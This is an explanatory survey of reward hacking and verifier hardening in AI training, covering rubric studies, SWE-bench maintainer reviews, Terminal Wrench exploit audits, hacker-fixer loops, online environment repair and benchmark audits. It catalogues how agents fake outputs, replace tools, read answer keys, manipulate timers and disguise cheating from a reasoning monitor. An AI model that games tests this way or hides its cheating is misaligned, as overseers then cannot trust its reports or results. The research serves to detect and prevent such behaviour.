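A model can learn the wrong behaviour from a rubric even when every criterion in it is correct. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. They used rubrics from RubricHub, a collection that an automated pipeline generated from reference answers. A weak judge model gave credit on many criteria where three stronger models did not, and a better judge reduced this problem considerably.

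The better judge didn't solve the problem of missing criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues had three frontier models compare the medical answers from before and after training. The three preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers became more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91). Overall quality fell by 1.02 points. The answers were longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

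The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly listed things to include. Such criteria made up 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria for checking correctness or avoiding something made up 8.6%. It is easier to list the facts a good answer contains than the many ways an answer can be misleading or padded. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the "include this" criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share of the others it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

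Physicians' rubrics have the same imbalance, but to a lesser degree. In HealthBench, 76.1% of the weight rewards including something and 22.5% goes to correctness or avoidance. The smaller imbalance may be an advantage of using experts, although the two collections contain different questions. HealthBench's criteria also favoured the trained model over the untrained one when judges without a rubric did not, so expert authorship alone doesn't remove the problem.

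Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational. They didn't retrain with more penalties in the rubrics, and they trained the model only once in each setting. The judges without a rubric may also dislike long answers. Even so, the results are a reason to check answer length in other experiments. In Mercor's second training run, the average final answer grew from 631 to 1,956 tokens. Foody and colleagues attribute part of the increase to the untrained model, which often replied briefly that it couldn't find the files.

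### Maintainers against tests

For code, the gap between automatic checks and expert opinion can be measured directly. METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, studied this gap in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It examined fixes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs in real Python projects.

METR recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 bugs, without being told who had written each one. They decided whether they would accept each patch and gave a reason if not. To measure how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these human patches.

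METR therefore divided the acceptance rate for AI patches by 68%. A model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were still 24.2 percentage points lower than the models' test results on average (standard error 2.7). Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some rejected patches had poor style or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the bug. A training reward based only on these tests would have scored all of them as perfect solutions.

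The maintainers' inconsistency doesn't explain the gap between their judgements and the models' test results. METR repeated the analysis with a looser standard, counting a patch as good if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to acceptance. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still only about half their test results.

The gap may be a different size today. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR expects better prompting could fix many of the problems. The agents also had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Test results improved faster than the maintainers' verdicts from one model to the next, but this trend was weak and disappeared when METR looked only at the best model available at each point in time.

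Maintainers of these projects write tests to check one specific change, and they read the code as well, so the tests were never meant to be the whole standard. This also explains the false rejections that OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes. In METR's small check, maintainers would have accepted a test-failing patch for only one of 27 bugs, but people had already screened this benchmark for unfair tests.

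### Real use or corrected drafts

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that, for most work, a laboratory can't collect in advance what experts know that tests leave out. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

His argument has four steps:

1. Models become good at what they can practise.
2. For most jobs, the available text describes the work but doesn't record people doing it. Training on it is like learning chess from commentary instead of games.
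3. Simulation can't fill the gap, because a model can't tell whether it has succeeded at something it doesn't yet understand. In many fields, success also depends on what customers or opponents do, and nobody knows this until they do it.
4. AI companies will therefore get the signal they need only by putting models to work in the economy.

Reed warns that he makes "bombastic claims", calls the second step partly a guess, and calls the point about customers speculative. He also makes exceptions for coding and some legal, marketing and communications work, where an AI company can learn from its own use of its models.

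The maintainer study he cites supports only part of his case. It shows that a laboratory that trusted the tests would overestimate its progress. It doesn't show that the missing information exists only in real use, since four paid reviewers supplied it. Mercor's lawyers similarly bring knowledge from past projects into a simulated one.

Reed's argument is stronger where experts can't predict the result. His example is choosing among drone designs for Ukraine's war effort. An experienced officer could write a rubric for a good design, but a design that meets it might still fail at the front. None of the experiments described here tested a model trained on expert rubrics in real work, so none measured how often a good score leads to a good result.

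Foody says an AI assistant makes experts much more efficient, but he disagrees with the view that models can draft the criteria and experts only need to correct them. He says a model can't reliably write criteria for its own mistakes, and that it might get half of them right and half wrong, which is too much noise for training. He makes an exception for teaching a weaker model with tasks from a stronger one. His estimate is informal and he sells expert labour, but there is good reason to expect the problem. Lawyers choose tasks that the strongest models fail, and a model that calculates the wrong liability will also write the wrong figure into the rubric.

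The evidence for having experts correct a model's draft rubric is better when the criteria don't depend on a difficult calculation. *RUBAS* suggests that reviewers mostly tighten what a model has already written. Experts may not need to work on the rubric directly. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) derives criteria from experts' margin comments on a text, and models with these criteria predicted the experts' comments better than models without any.

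A reviewer can more easily spot a criterion that is too lenient than notice that the draft never penalises false claims or padding. Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that such omissions cause much of the harm.

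## Searching for exploitable reward bugs

An expert reading a rubric can easily overlook what it omits. When a program does the scoring, a coding agent can look for omissions by trying to earn the reward without doing the task. One success is enough to show that the verifier has a bug, so the agent doesn't have to judge whether the verifier is good in general.

A failed search proves much less. If an attacker succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Three failures are still compatible with a success rate as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. After 49 failures, the upper limit is about 6%. These limits apply only to the attacker tested, and a stronger model or one that tries a new approach may succeed.

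### How many verifiers agents can cheat

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,860 command-line tasks from five public collections. They told agents to pass each task's verifier without solving the task as intended, and the agents couldn't read the verifier's code. More than 40,000 attempts turned up 395 possibly hackable tasks, and a more persistent round with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 confirmed 331 of them.

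In the second round, 4,848 attempts passed, and a judge model classified 3,632 (75%) of them as hacks rather than honest solutions. Claude Opus 4.6 ignored the instruction to cheat and solved the task properly 1,027 times in all, compared with 38 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some strong models make poor attackers because honest solutions don't expose weaknesses.

The table lists the main kinds of exploit. One attempt can belong to several.

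| Kind | Attempts | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow solution | 2,243 | Passes the tests with code that has no real logic |
| Faked output | 1,071 | Supplies the expected result without computing it |
| Loophole in the wording | 849 | Follows the letter of the task but not its purpose |
| Reading the answers | 529 | Finds the tests or the answer key |
| Replaced tools | 428 | Swaps a program or library that the verifier relies on |
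| Altered inputs | 322 | Changes shared data that the verifier uses |
| Faked measurements | 236 | Manipulates a timer, a counter or the score |

Many tasks have several weaknesses. In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed with fake software packages, a fake running process, or a fake tool that reported the right resolutions, so fixing one of these weaknesses leaves the other two.

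Two later papers by overlapping teams report different numbers of hackable tasks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 out of 1,968 (16%), and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports 409 out of 1,860 (22%). For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used collection of 89 tasks, the first paper reports 13 and the second 47.

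The two papers almost certainly use the same data, so the rise from 16% to 22% is not evidence that verifiers got worse or attackers got better. Both report 3,632 hacks among 4,848 passing attempts by the same three models, and both find 238 hackable tasks in SETA, the largest collection. The total of 1,968 counts 108 tasks twice because the collections overlap, but this explains only about one percentage point of the difference. The rest comes from the Terminal-Bench family of collections, where Zhong and colleagues count 85 hackable tasks and Zeng and colleagues count 171. Neither paper explains why these counts differ.

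Terminal-Bench 2.0 has also been superseded by version 2.1, which revised 28 of its 89 tasks after a community review, according to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026). *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) notes that the 3,632 attempts include less serious shortcuts as well as serious exploits. Because the agents were told to cheat, the counts measure what the verifiers allow, not how often a model in training would cheat.

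### The hacker–fixer loop

Hardening means changing a verifier or environment so that known exploits no longer earn reward. Zhong and colleagues automate it with three agents: a hacker, a fixer and a solver. The solver first gets up to four attempts at the original task, and the system drops tasks it can't solve. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The hacker gets up to three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task. After a failure, it sees a summary of what went wrong. If all three attempts fail, the loop ends.
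2. The fixer reads the successful attack and edits the verifier or the container to block it. It can also report that the attack was really an honest solution.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly under the new verifier. If it passes, the change stays. If it fails, the system discards the change and gives the fixer a record of the failure.
4. The hacker attacks the new version, for up to ten rounds.

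Without the solver, the fixer could block every exploit by writing a verifier that rejects everything.

The hacker can read the verifier's code for most of the process, although a model in training can't. This helps on KernelBench, where the task is to write a program for a graphics processor that runs faster than a reference program. The reward is the speed-up, which is the reference's running time divided by that of the model's program. On one task, the hacker slowed down the reference and got a reported speed-up of about 94,000. Attackers without the code didn't find this exploit in 49 attempts. The fixers can also share repairs through a common pool, which saves work when many tasks use the same scoring code.

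Gemini 3 Flash was both the hacker and the fixer. Zhong and colleagues then had stronger models attack the hardened verifiers without seeing the code. They call this a weak-to-strong test, because builders have to prepare environments for models more capable than today's. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded before and after hardening.

| Benchmark | Stronger model | Successful attacks | Honest solutions accepted |
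|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% → 0% | 98% → 98% |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% → 0% | 90% → 92% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% → 17% | 76% → 65% |

The KernelBench result comes from a single task, though all 100 tasks in the run share the same scoring code. The verifier also needed a correction after the loop had finished, because it rejected every honest solution from both stronger models. To save computing time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. That solution never used the standard way of loading a custom program, so nothing stopped the fixer from blocking that method. The researchers then showed the fixer one rejected solution and asked for the smallest possible change. The change restored the acceptance rates without letting any of the test attacks through.

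Reading the code and sharing repairs both helped. With neither, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate on KernelBench stayed at 61%.

Terminal Bench was harder because its 77 tasks have little in common. The share of tasks where at least one of three attacks succeeded fell from 56% to 30%. This figure may matter more for training, where a model attempts a task many times and the update can reinforce an exploit that succeeds only once. Eight exploit strategies that people had discovered still worked in 39% of attempts, down from 50%. When the hacker couldn't read the verifier, hardening made these strategies slightly more successful, possibly because the repairs added code that an attacker could use.

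The repairs also caused false rejections, even with a solver in the loop, because one solver attempt per repair can't cover every valid approach. In a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a check that compared results with a reference calculation. The check blocked attackers who only pretended that the program had finished calculating, but it also rejected honest solutions that changed the formula in a reasonable way.

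Better verifier code can't fix every task. For example, one task asks the agent to erase a file securely by overwriting it several times, but from inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

### Moving the verifier out of reach

Many of these exploits work because the verifier runs in the same container that the agent has been changing. Zeng and colleagues therefore score the work in a fresh container. Before the loop begins, their system runs the reference solution, records which files it changes, and uses this to list the files to copy over. The fixer can also edit the list, because copying a whole project folder, for example, might bring along tests that the agent has altered.

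The new version also checks repairs more thoroughly. A model reviews each change to see whether it weakens the test or alters the task. The system then replays known honest solutions, all of which must pass. Finally, a solver attempts the original task without hints.

The researchers hardened 102 Terminal Bench tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna and tested them with three stronger models. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5, the most successful attacker.

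| Attempts that passed | Original | After separation | After the full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attacks without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks with a list of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation alone removed most of the known exploits. It did almost nothing against attackers that could read the verifier, because they could still submit files that fooled the checks. The loop helped against these attackers, but the three models still succeeded in 40–63% of their attempts. A model in training normally can't read the verifier, so the second row is closer to its situation. But training gives it thousands of attempts with a score after each one, while the test attackers had three attempts and no such feedback.

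Most of the benefit against attackers without help came in the first five rounds, when their success rate fell to 13.1%. Ten more rounds lowered it by only one percentage point. The success rate of attackers with the code kept falling, from 72.9% after five rounds to 63.1% after fifteen.

A task to repair the astronomy library Astropy is an example of what the later rounds find. The hacker first replaced the tests. When the fixer supplied its own tests, the hacker tampered with a library function they used, and then with the fixer's substitute for that function. Later attacks skipped tests or ended the run early. A single fix based on attacks collected in advance missed some of these weaknesses. Claude Opus 5 defeated that fix in all three attempts, but failed in all three against the version from the loop.

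Without the extra checks on repairs, the share of honest solutions accepted fell to 71.2%. In a task about building an image classifier, one repair worked with all 11 stored solutions but would have broken a twelfth because it left a necessary file off the copying list. The new solver's attempt exposed the mistake.

Model usage cost an estimated average of $1.45 per Terminal Bench task, $1.65 per SETA task and $4.42 per KernelBench task, excluding some judge and review calls. On 155 SETA tasks that earlier attacks had shown to be hackable, Claude Opus 5's success rate without help fell from 90.1% to 35.1%. This result is especially relevant to builders who let agents write tasks, because SETA's tasks are automatically generated.

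A verifier that the loop labels robust may still be exploitable. On one KernelBench task, the loop stopped after three failed attacks and labelled the verifier robust. Claude Opus 5 then found an exploit that moved most of the calculation to a part of the computer that the timer didn't measure.

### Checking hacks and repairs by running them

Running an attack shows that it earns the reward, but a separate check is needed to establish that it didn't do the task. Zhong, Zeng and their colleagues used judge models for this check. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) executed code instead wherever possible.

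Rajan tested 49 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The attacker received the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, and proposed patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. A program checked whether each passing patch was textually identical to the reference solution. If not, a model wrote a short script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and the script ran on both versions. A task counted as hackable if any passing patch behaved differently from the reference solution.

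| Attacker | Tasks that accept a different patch | Difference on an input described in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference solution | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The right-hand column is stricter, since a correct patch can differ from the reference in ways the issue leaves open. The rate depends so much on the attacker that a hackability figure means little unless the attacker is reported with it. Rajan also tested R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4. Of the 16 tasks that allowed a clear result, two were hackable and two more may have been, but the run hadn't kept enough of the exploit files to tell.

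An audit that doesn't compare exploits with the reference solution can mistake correct work for cheating. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the reference solution, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were the reference fix. For a small bug, the correct repair is often the shortest way to pass the tests.

Models were worse at repairing the tests. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write new tests to block the exploits, and 65 of 105 (61.9%) failed on the reference solution. After a filter discarded such tests, a judge model decided whether the remaining ones blocked the exploits. It was wrong in 16 of the 42 cases that could be checked by running the tests. In a run without the filter, the judge rated seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. These are small samples from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, but the judge was wrong often enough that its verdict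 alone is a poor basis for accepting a repair.

Rajan also looked for wrong patches in training data, where nobody had told the agents to cheat. In one set, made up of successful attempts used to train the open coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B, 19.4% of 873 patches gave a different answer from the reference on a case the issue described. A model judged 60 patches (6.9%) to be wrong fixes, and adding those that a second model flagged raised the share to 10.5%. Some were ordinary mistakes that the tests missed. Others look like deliberate hacks, such as a patch that recognised the test's random numbers and returned stored answers.

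Repair worked much better on this data when the outcome depended on running the code. A second pass over the remaining attempts found another 264 wrong fixes, bringing the total to 324. For 290 of the 324, Rajan's system produced a test that the reference solution passed and the wrong patch failed.

Attacks can also miss a weak verifier. An agent looking for shortcuts failed to cheat on any of 61 scientific tasks. Rajan then tested how much error the verifiers tolerate by corrupting the reference solutions' outputs for 40 such tasks and running the verifiers again. Five verifiers accepted clearly wrong results, including one that checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table.

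### Predicting which loophole a model will find

A judge model can have many flaws, and a builder may want to know which one will matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare answers to maths problems with a reference. Such judges sometimes accept an empty answer or a bare claim that the answer is correct. The researchers predict the first flaw a model will exploit from its exposure,

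E = N · h · f,

where N is the number of rollouts per training step, h is the share of rollouts in which the untrained policy produces the pattern, and f is the judge's false-acceptance rate for it. Suppose there are 256 rollouts per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 6 rewards per step. One that appears in 0.3% and fools the judge 90% of the time earns only 0.7, so training is likely to reinforce the first pattern sooner.

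The model exploited a judge's flaw in 12 of the 36 main training runs, which used seven judges. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs but the highest false-acceptance rate in only six. Overall accuracy predicted exploitation poorly. On hard problems, a judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs, while one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in one of three. The more accurate judge was exploited more because it accepted certain empty answers more often.

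Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q of the rollouts, each accepted rollout therefore has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

This is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% and 0.7 when it accepts 64%. On hard problems, a cheating rollout may be the only one that earns any reward, so the update reinforces it strongly. Builders want tasks that models often fail, but a flaw in the verifier may do the most damage on those same tasks.

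The evidence comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems with whole-number answers. The model rarely cheated on its own, with 19 suspicious responses out of 174,760, so the researchers planted the patterns in its earlier training data. The method can only rank patterns already on the list, and it predicts only the first exploit. In three of six runs with two planted patterns, the other pattern later took over, although its exposure before training was below the lowest level at which exploitation began in the main runs.

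### Repairing environments during training

In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) at Tencent used the model being trained to find exploitable bugs. They showed a 4-billion-parameter model examples of both honest work and cheating, then trained it on 256 repositories with deliberate weaknesses. Without any defence, cheating was rare for the first 50 of 160 training steps, began rising sharply at step 72, and reached 66% of rollouts in the last ten steps. A search with the starting model could easily have missed the cheating that emerged later.

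The repair procedure runs alongside training:

1. The current verifier scores every rollout, and suspected cheating keeps its reward.
2. Detectors examine the rollouts that passed. They look for changes to protected test files, access to data the solution shouldn't need, interference with the scoring, and different results in a clean container. For tasks with few tests, the system tries new inputs and looks for disagreement between passing solutions.
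3. A 32-billion-parameter model proposes a repair.
4. The system accepts the repair only if the task and its existing checks stay intact, the exploit now fails, and the reference and earlier honest solutions still pass.
5. Later training steps use the repaired environment, and the system tries the same repair on similar ones.

Punishing suspected cheating can teach a model to hide it, which is a reason to leave the reward in place. The table compares several approaches. The last column gives the share of 120 new tasks that the model solved at least once in eight attempts.

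| Response to suspected cheating | Cheating rollouts in training | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Penalty from a judge that reads the model's reasoning | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Remove the task | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Penalty based on the execution detectors | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Ignore the rollout in the update | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair the environment | 0.06% | 46.7% |

The judge that read the model's reasoning caught less than 1% of cheating after step 67, because the model had learned to disguise its cheating. Bercovich and colleagues found a similar weakness without any training. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of hacks when it saw the attackers' full reasoning and 44% when it saw only their actions. Removing suspicious tasks also failed, because it left only 5 of the 256 tasks.

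The execution detectors account for nearly all of the reduction in cheating, because the penalty and the filter that used them also kept cheating below 0.25%. Repair itself added seven to eight points on new tasks. This gain is plausible, since repaired tasks still provide a useful training signal. The statistical tests of the gain resampled the 120 tasks but didn't repeat the training, so they don't measure how much the result would vary between runs.

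Lu and colleagues also argue that false alarms are harmless, assuming that all correct solutions get the same result from every permitted test. If a detector flags an honest solution, a repair to the verifier would have to make that solution fail while the reference solution still passes, which is impossible under this assumption. But correct solutions often differ in ways the task leaves open, like the Django fix in an unexpected file. A repair could then reject a valid approach and still pass the checks, unless an earlier honest solution had used that approach.

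The researchers chose the weaknesses themselves, and the detectors look for similar kinds of interference. The trained model didn't exploit two other types of weakness that were absent from its training, which is encouraging, but the researchers built those for the experiment too. An exploit that every detector missed would still earn its full reward and never trigger a repair.

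## Human checking of environment quality

Automatic checks catch only the kinds of faults that someone thought to test for. A person may still have to check whether the finished task is clear, possible and fairly scored. Builders call this work quality assurance, and several say it now limits how fast they can grow.

### What a checker does

The most direct check is to have someone do the task blind. METR's *Quality Assurance* gives instructions for doing this with tasks written to test AI agents. The tester can't be the task's author and should know nothing about the task except its prompt. A programming task needs a tester with at least a few years of experience, who gets the same files, software and restrictions as the agent. Testers may use AI tools. They time their work, record their progress about every 30 minutes, and answer questions about the task afterward.

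A successful blind solve shows that the task is possible, but it tests the verifier on only one person's solution. The checker therefore also reads rollouts and decides whether the model or the task caused each failure. Mechanize describes a verifier that required a particular parameter name in a web interface, although nothing available to the model specified it. The resulting score of 0 looks the same as one for a real mistake.

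Checkers can find some faults only by following a rollout step by step. Auriel W, who worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, describes simulated sales software that returns customer data several minutes out of date. The model makes a sensible decision based on the old data and is penalized for it. Auriel W's rule of thumb is that if more than 5% of episodes fail because of the environment, builders should fix the environment before blaming the model.

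People also need to read successful rollouts, because a model can pass a task that isn't fair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes 31 tasks that the company judged almost impossible but that its model GPT-5.2 solved. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

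After finding a fault, the checker changes the prompt, the environment or the verifier and tests again. A new verifier can sometimes rescore completed rollouts, but a changed prompt or environment requires new ones. One fault can also hide another. If a verifier rejects every attempt because of a parameter name, the checker may not learn how the other tests treat those attempts until they remove that requirement.

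Each correction depends on the result of the previous round, so the rounds have to run one after another. If a rollout takes three hours and a task needs eight rounds of correction, the checker waits 24 hours in total, even if each round runs 50 rollouts at once. For very long tasks, METR allows a shortened check in which the tester reads the instructions, explores the container and describes an approach, sometimes with hints or a partial solution. This saves time but can miss faults in the parts that nobody tried.

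Programs can do some of this checking. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) checked every task against eight criteria. Automatic checks covered four, including whether the verifier rejects empty, constant and random answers. Two of the researchers then independently reviewed every task against all eight, including whether the instructions were clear and the scenario plausible. They rewrote and reviewed again any task they disagreed on. The work took each of them about 32 hours, one of the few published figures for reviewers' time.

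### A week for each task

Mechanize describes its engineers' week on its undated page for job applicants. The company sells tasks, so it has a reason to emphasise how much care goes into them. Agents write the code because the company considers people too slow at it, but a typical task still takes about a week from idea to submission.

According to Mechanize, finding an idea and writing a first verifier is usually the easy part. Most of the effort goes into making the verifier robust, fair and consistent. This takes many rounds, and each is slowed by the long rollouts of the strongest agents, so engineers sometimes start a second task while they wait. Each submitted task then goes through a further review. In *How we interview software engineers*, Mechanize says it wants people who can debug subtle failures that agents don't resolve on their own.

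This account suggests that writing code is no longer the main limit at Mechanize, but it doesn't show how much agents have shortened the work, because the page includes no comparison with the time before agents. The company also asks for harder tasks as models improve, so a task could still take a week even if agents make every step faster.

Mechanize is automating parts of its quality assurance to free reviewers' time, and it expects to automate more of task creation. It also expects tasks to become complex enough to need teams of engineers, which would require more checking.

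The people Barber and Denain interviewed described a similar limit. One founder called maintaining quality while growing the "number one bottleneck". The founder said experts aren't that hard to find, but managing them and controlling the quality of their work is hard. Another founder said the only thing keeping the company from earning more was the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality.

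A researcher at a newer model developer agreed that it is hard to find people to oversee the work, and worried about contractors who have language models do the job for them. Coding agents can make this worse, because a contractor can now produce a plausible task in minutes and leave the supervisor to find out whether it works. The researcher's opinion carries some extra weight because model developers gain less than vendors from making environments sound difficult. However, the interviews date from early 2026 at the latest, and models have become much better at reviewing code since then.

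### People who check the automatic checks

Reflection kept nearly one million tasks to train its model Beam, too many for people to spend a week checking each one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how the company divided the checking among programs, judge models and people.

For tasks on code repositories, judge models first compare the description, the tests and the reference solution. A stricter review then asks three questions:

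- Can a solver work out every tested requirement from the description and the visible code?
- Do the tests enforce what the description asks for?
- Could a trivial or incomplete solution pass?

The judge doesn't see the reference solution at this stage, because the solver won't see it either. It answers each question three times, and a single negative verdict rejects the task. If each of the nine verdicts independently had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound task, only 0.95⁹ ≈ 63% of sound tasks would survive.

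Two agents then examine the tasks. One looks for reasonable solutions that the tests reject and, where practical, writes and runs one. The other lists the requirements before it sees the hidden tests, then tries to pass them with an incomplete or incorrect solution.

Command-line tasks go through a similar process, whether they come from vendors or from Reflection's own generators. Over five runs, the reference solution must score 1 every time, and a script that does nothing must score 0 every time. A verifier that wrongly fails the reference solution one time in ten would still pass this check 59% of the time, so the check reliably catches only frequent inconsistencies. A judge model then runs more than 15 quality checks, including one for whether the verifier tests requirements missing from the instructions.

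Expert annotators measure how well these automatic checks work and look for places where a judge's verdicts don't match the purpose of the check. Reflection also rewrites the checks when it finds a new kind of fault in a batch of vendor or generated tasks. Some generated tasks, for example, asked the model to work with a program whose contents were supposed to be hidden, but the model could open and analyse the program. People review some tasks and rollouts alongside the automatic review, and Reflection reports faults to its vendors.

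This arrangement relies less on people than Mechanize's does. When an annotator corrects a badly worded check, the correction applies to every later task. Reflection doesn't say how many hours the annotators worked or how often they disagreed with the judges, so its report doesn't show how much human time the arrangement saved.

### Faults in tasks that people already trusted

Audits of well-known benchmarks show that earlier reviewers can miss a lot. Builders make training sets in much the same way as benchmarks.

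| Benchmark | Reason to trust it | Who audited it | Share with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Three engineers had reviewed each problem | At least six engineers per problem | 59.4% of 138 audited problems |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI had recommended it as the replacement | Agents supervised by a researcher, and five engineers per task | About 30% of 731 tasks |
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematicians had vetted the problems | Models, then people | 42% of 350 problems |

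People did nearly all the checking of SWE-bench Verified. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems and keep the 500 that seemed fair. For a later audit, it ran its o3 model 64 times on each problem and selected the 138 that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six engineers then reviewed each of these, and another team confirmed any fault they reported.

The auditors found 82 faulty problems. In 49, the tests required details of one particular solution, and in 26 they checked for something the problem description didn't mention. For example, the description of one problem from the mathematics library SymPy covers one bug in a function, but the tests also check fixes for two others.

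The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that were difficult for o3. Across the whole benchmark, at least 16.4% of problems are faulty (82 of 500). The audit was also likely to miss problems whose tests accept wrong solutions, because o3 probably passes those often.

Agents had a larger part in the audit of SWE-bench Pro that OpenAI describes. An automatic filter used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 of the 731 tasks. Agents based on OpenAI's Codex then examined each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and inspect the repository, which helped them tell whether nearby code filled a gap in the task description. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken.

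Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own opinions before looking at the automatic analysis and together found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). The two groups chose overlapping fault categories in 74% of cases.

Most of the difference between the two totals comes from tests that check too little. This was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Without those tasks, the totals are 24.7% for the engineers and 23.3% for the agents. To notice a missing test, a reviewer has to imagine a wrong solution that would pass, and the agents were apparently worse at this.

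Both groups looked only at tasks the filter had flagged, so faults in the other 445 could raise the total. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a review of the whole set that gave a lower figure, finding 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. The reviewer counted tasks that were ambiguous or had overly narrow tests, so the top of the range roughly matches OpenAI's figures if tasks with weak tests are left out.

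AI models first searched FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, for errors, and people then decided what to change. In a May 2026 notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch thought most of the flags were right but planned a thorough human review before changing anything. In June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that 135 problems had been corrected and 12 removed. That is 42% of the problems, up from the third flagged in May, so people may have found errors that the models had missed, or the final count may include less serious ones.

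FrontierMath has the simplest kind of verifier, since a program only compares the model's answer with a stored one, and nobody has to set up a repository. Errors are still common, probably because the problems are so hard to check. Solving a typical problem without seeing the stored answer takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest ones take days.

These audits support the claim that checking is difficult, but they don't show that more human checking of the same kind would be enough, since three engineers had approved every faulty problem in SWE-bench Verified. The audits also partly support the opposing claim that models can take over much of the work, because models did the first search in two of the three audits.

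### Models as reviewers

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to an agent on a much larger scale in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. Claude Opus 4.7 inspected 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a major fault, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of them. The share was 14.1% for coding tasks and 41.5% for medical tasks.

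People then checked samples of these reports. They fully confirmed 73% of 56 reported major faults, and 91% were at least partly correct. On SWE-bench Verified, where the agent could also read rollouts, they fully confirmed 23 of 25. Across eight benchmarks, the agent also flagged more major faults when it had rollouts, probably for the same reason that human checkers read them.

Measuring what an agent misses is harder, because nobody has a complete list of faults. Wang and colleagues compared an agent's findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had made independently. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, found 14 of the 21 faults behind these repairs, or 17 including partial matches. A builder who relied on this agent alone would have missed about a fifth to a third of the faults that people had noticed.

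People also miss faults that models find. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used models to compare each task's instructions, reference solution, verifier and environment. The creators of ScienceAgentBench and nine experts had already reviewed its 102 tasks over several rounds, but Tu, Wang and colleagues found 12 faults that the creators then confirmed. One task asked for a list of drugs written as SMILES strings, a notation for chemical structures, but the verifier looked for the name "Foscarnet".

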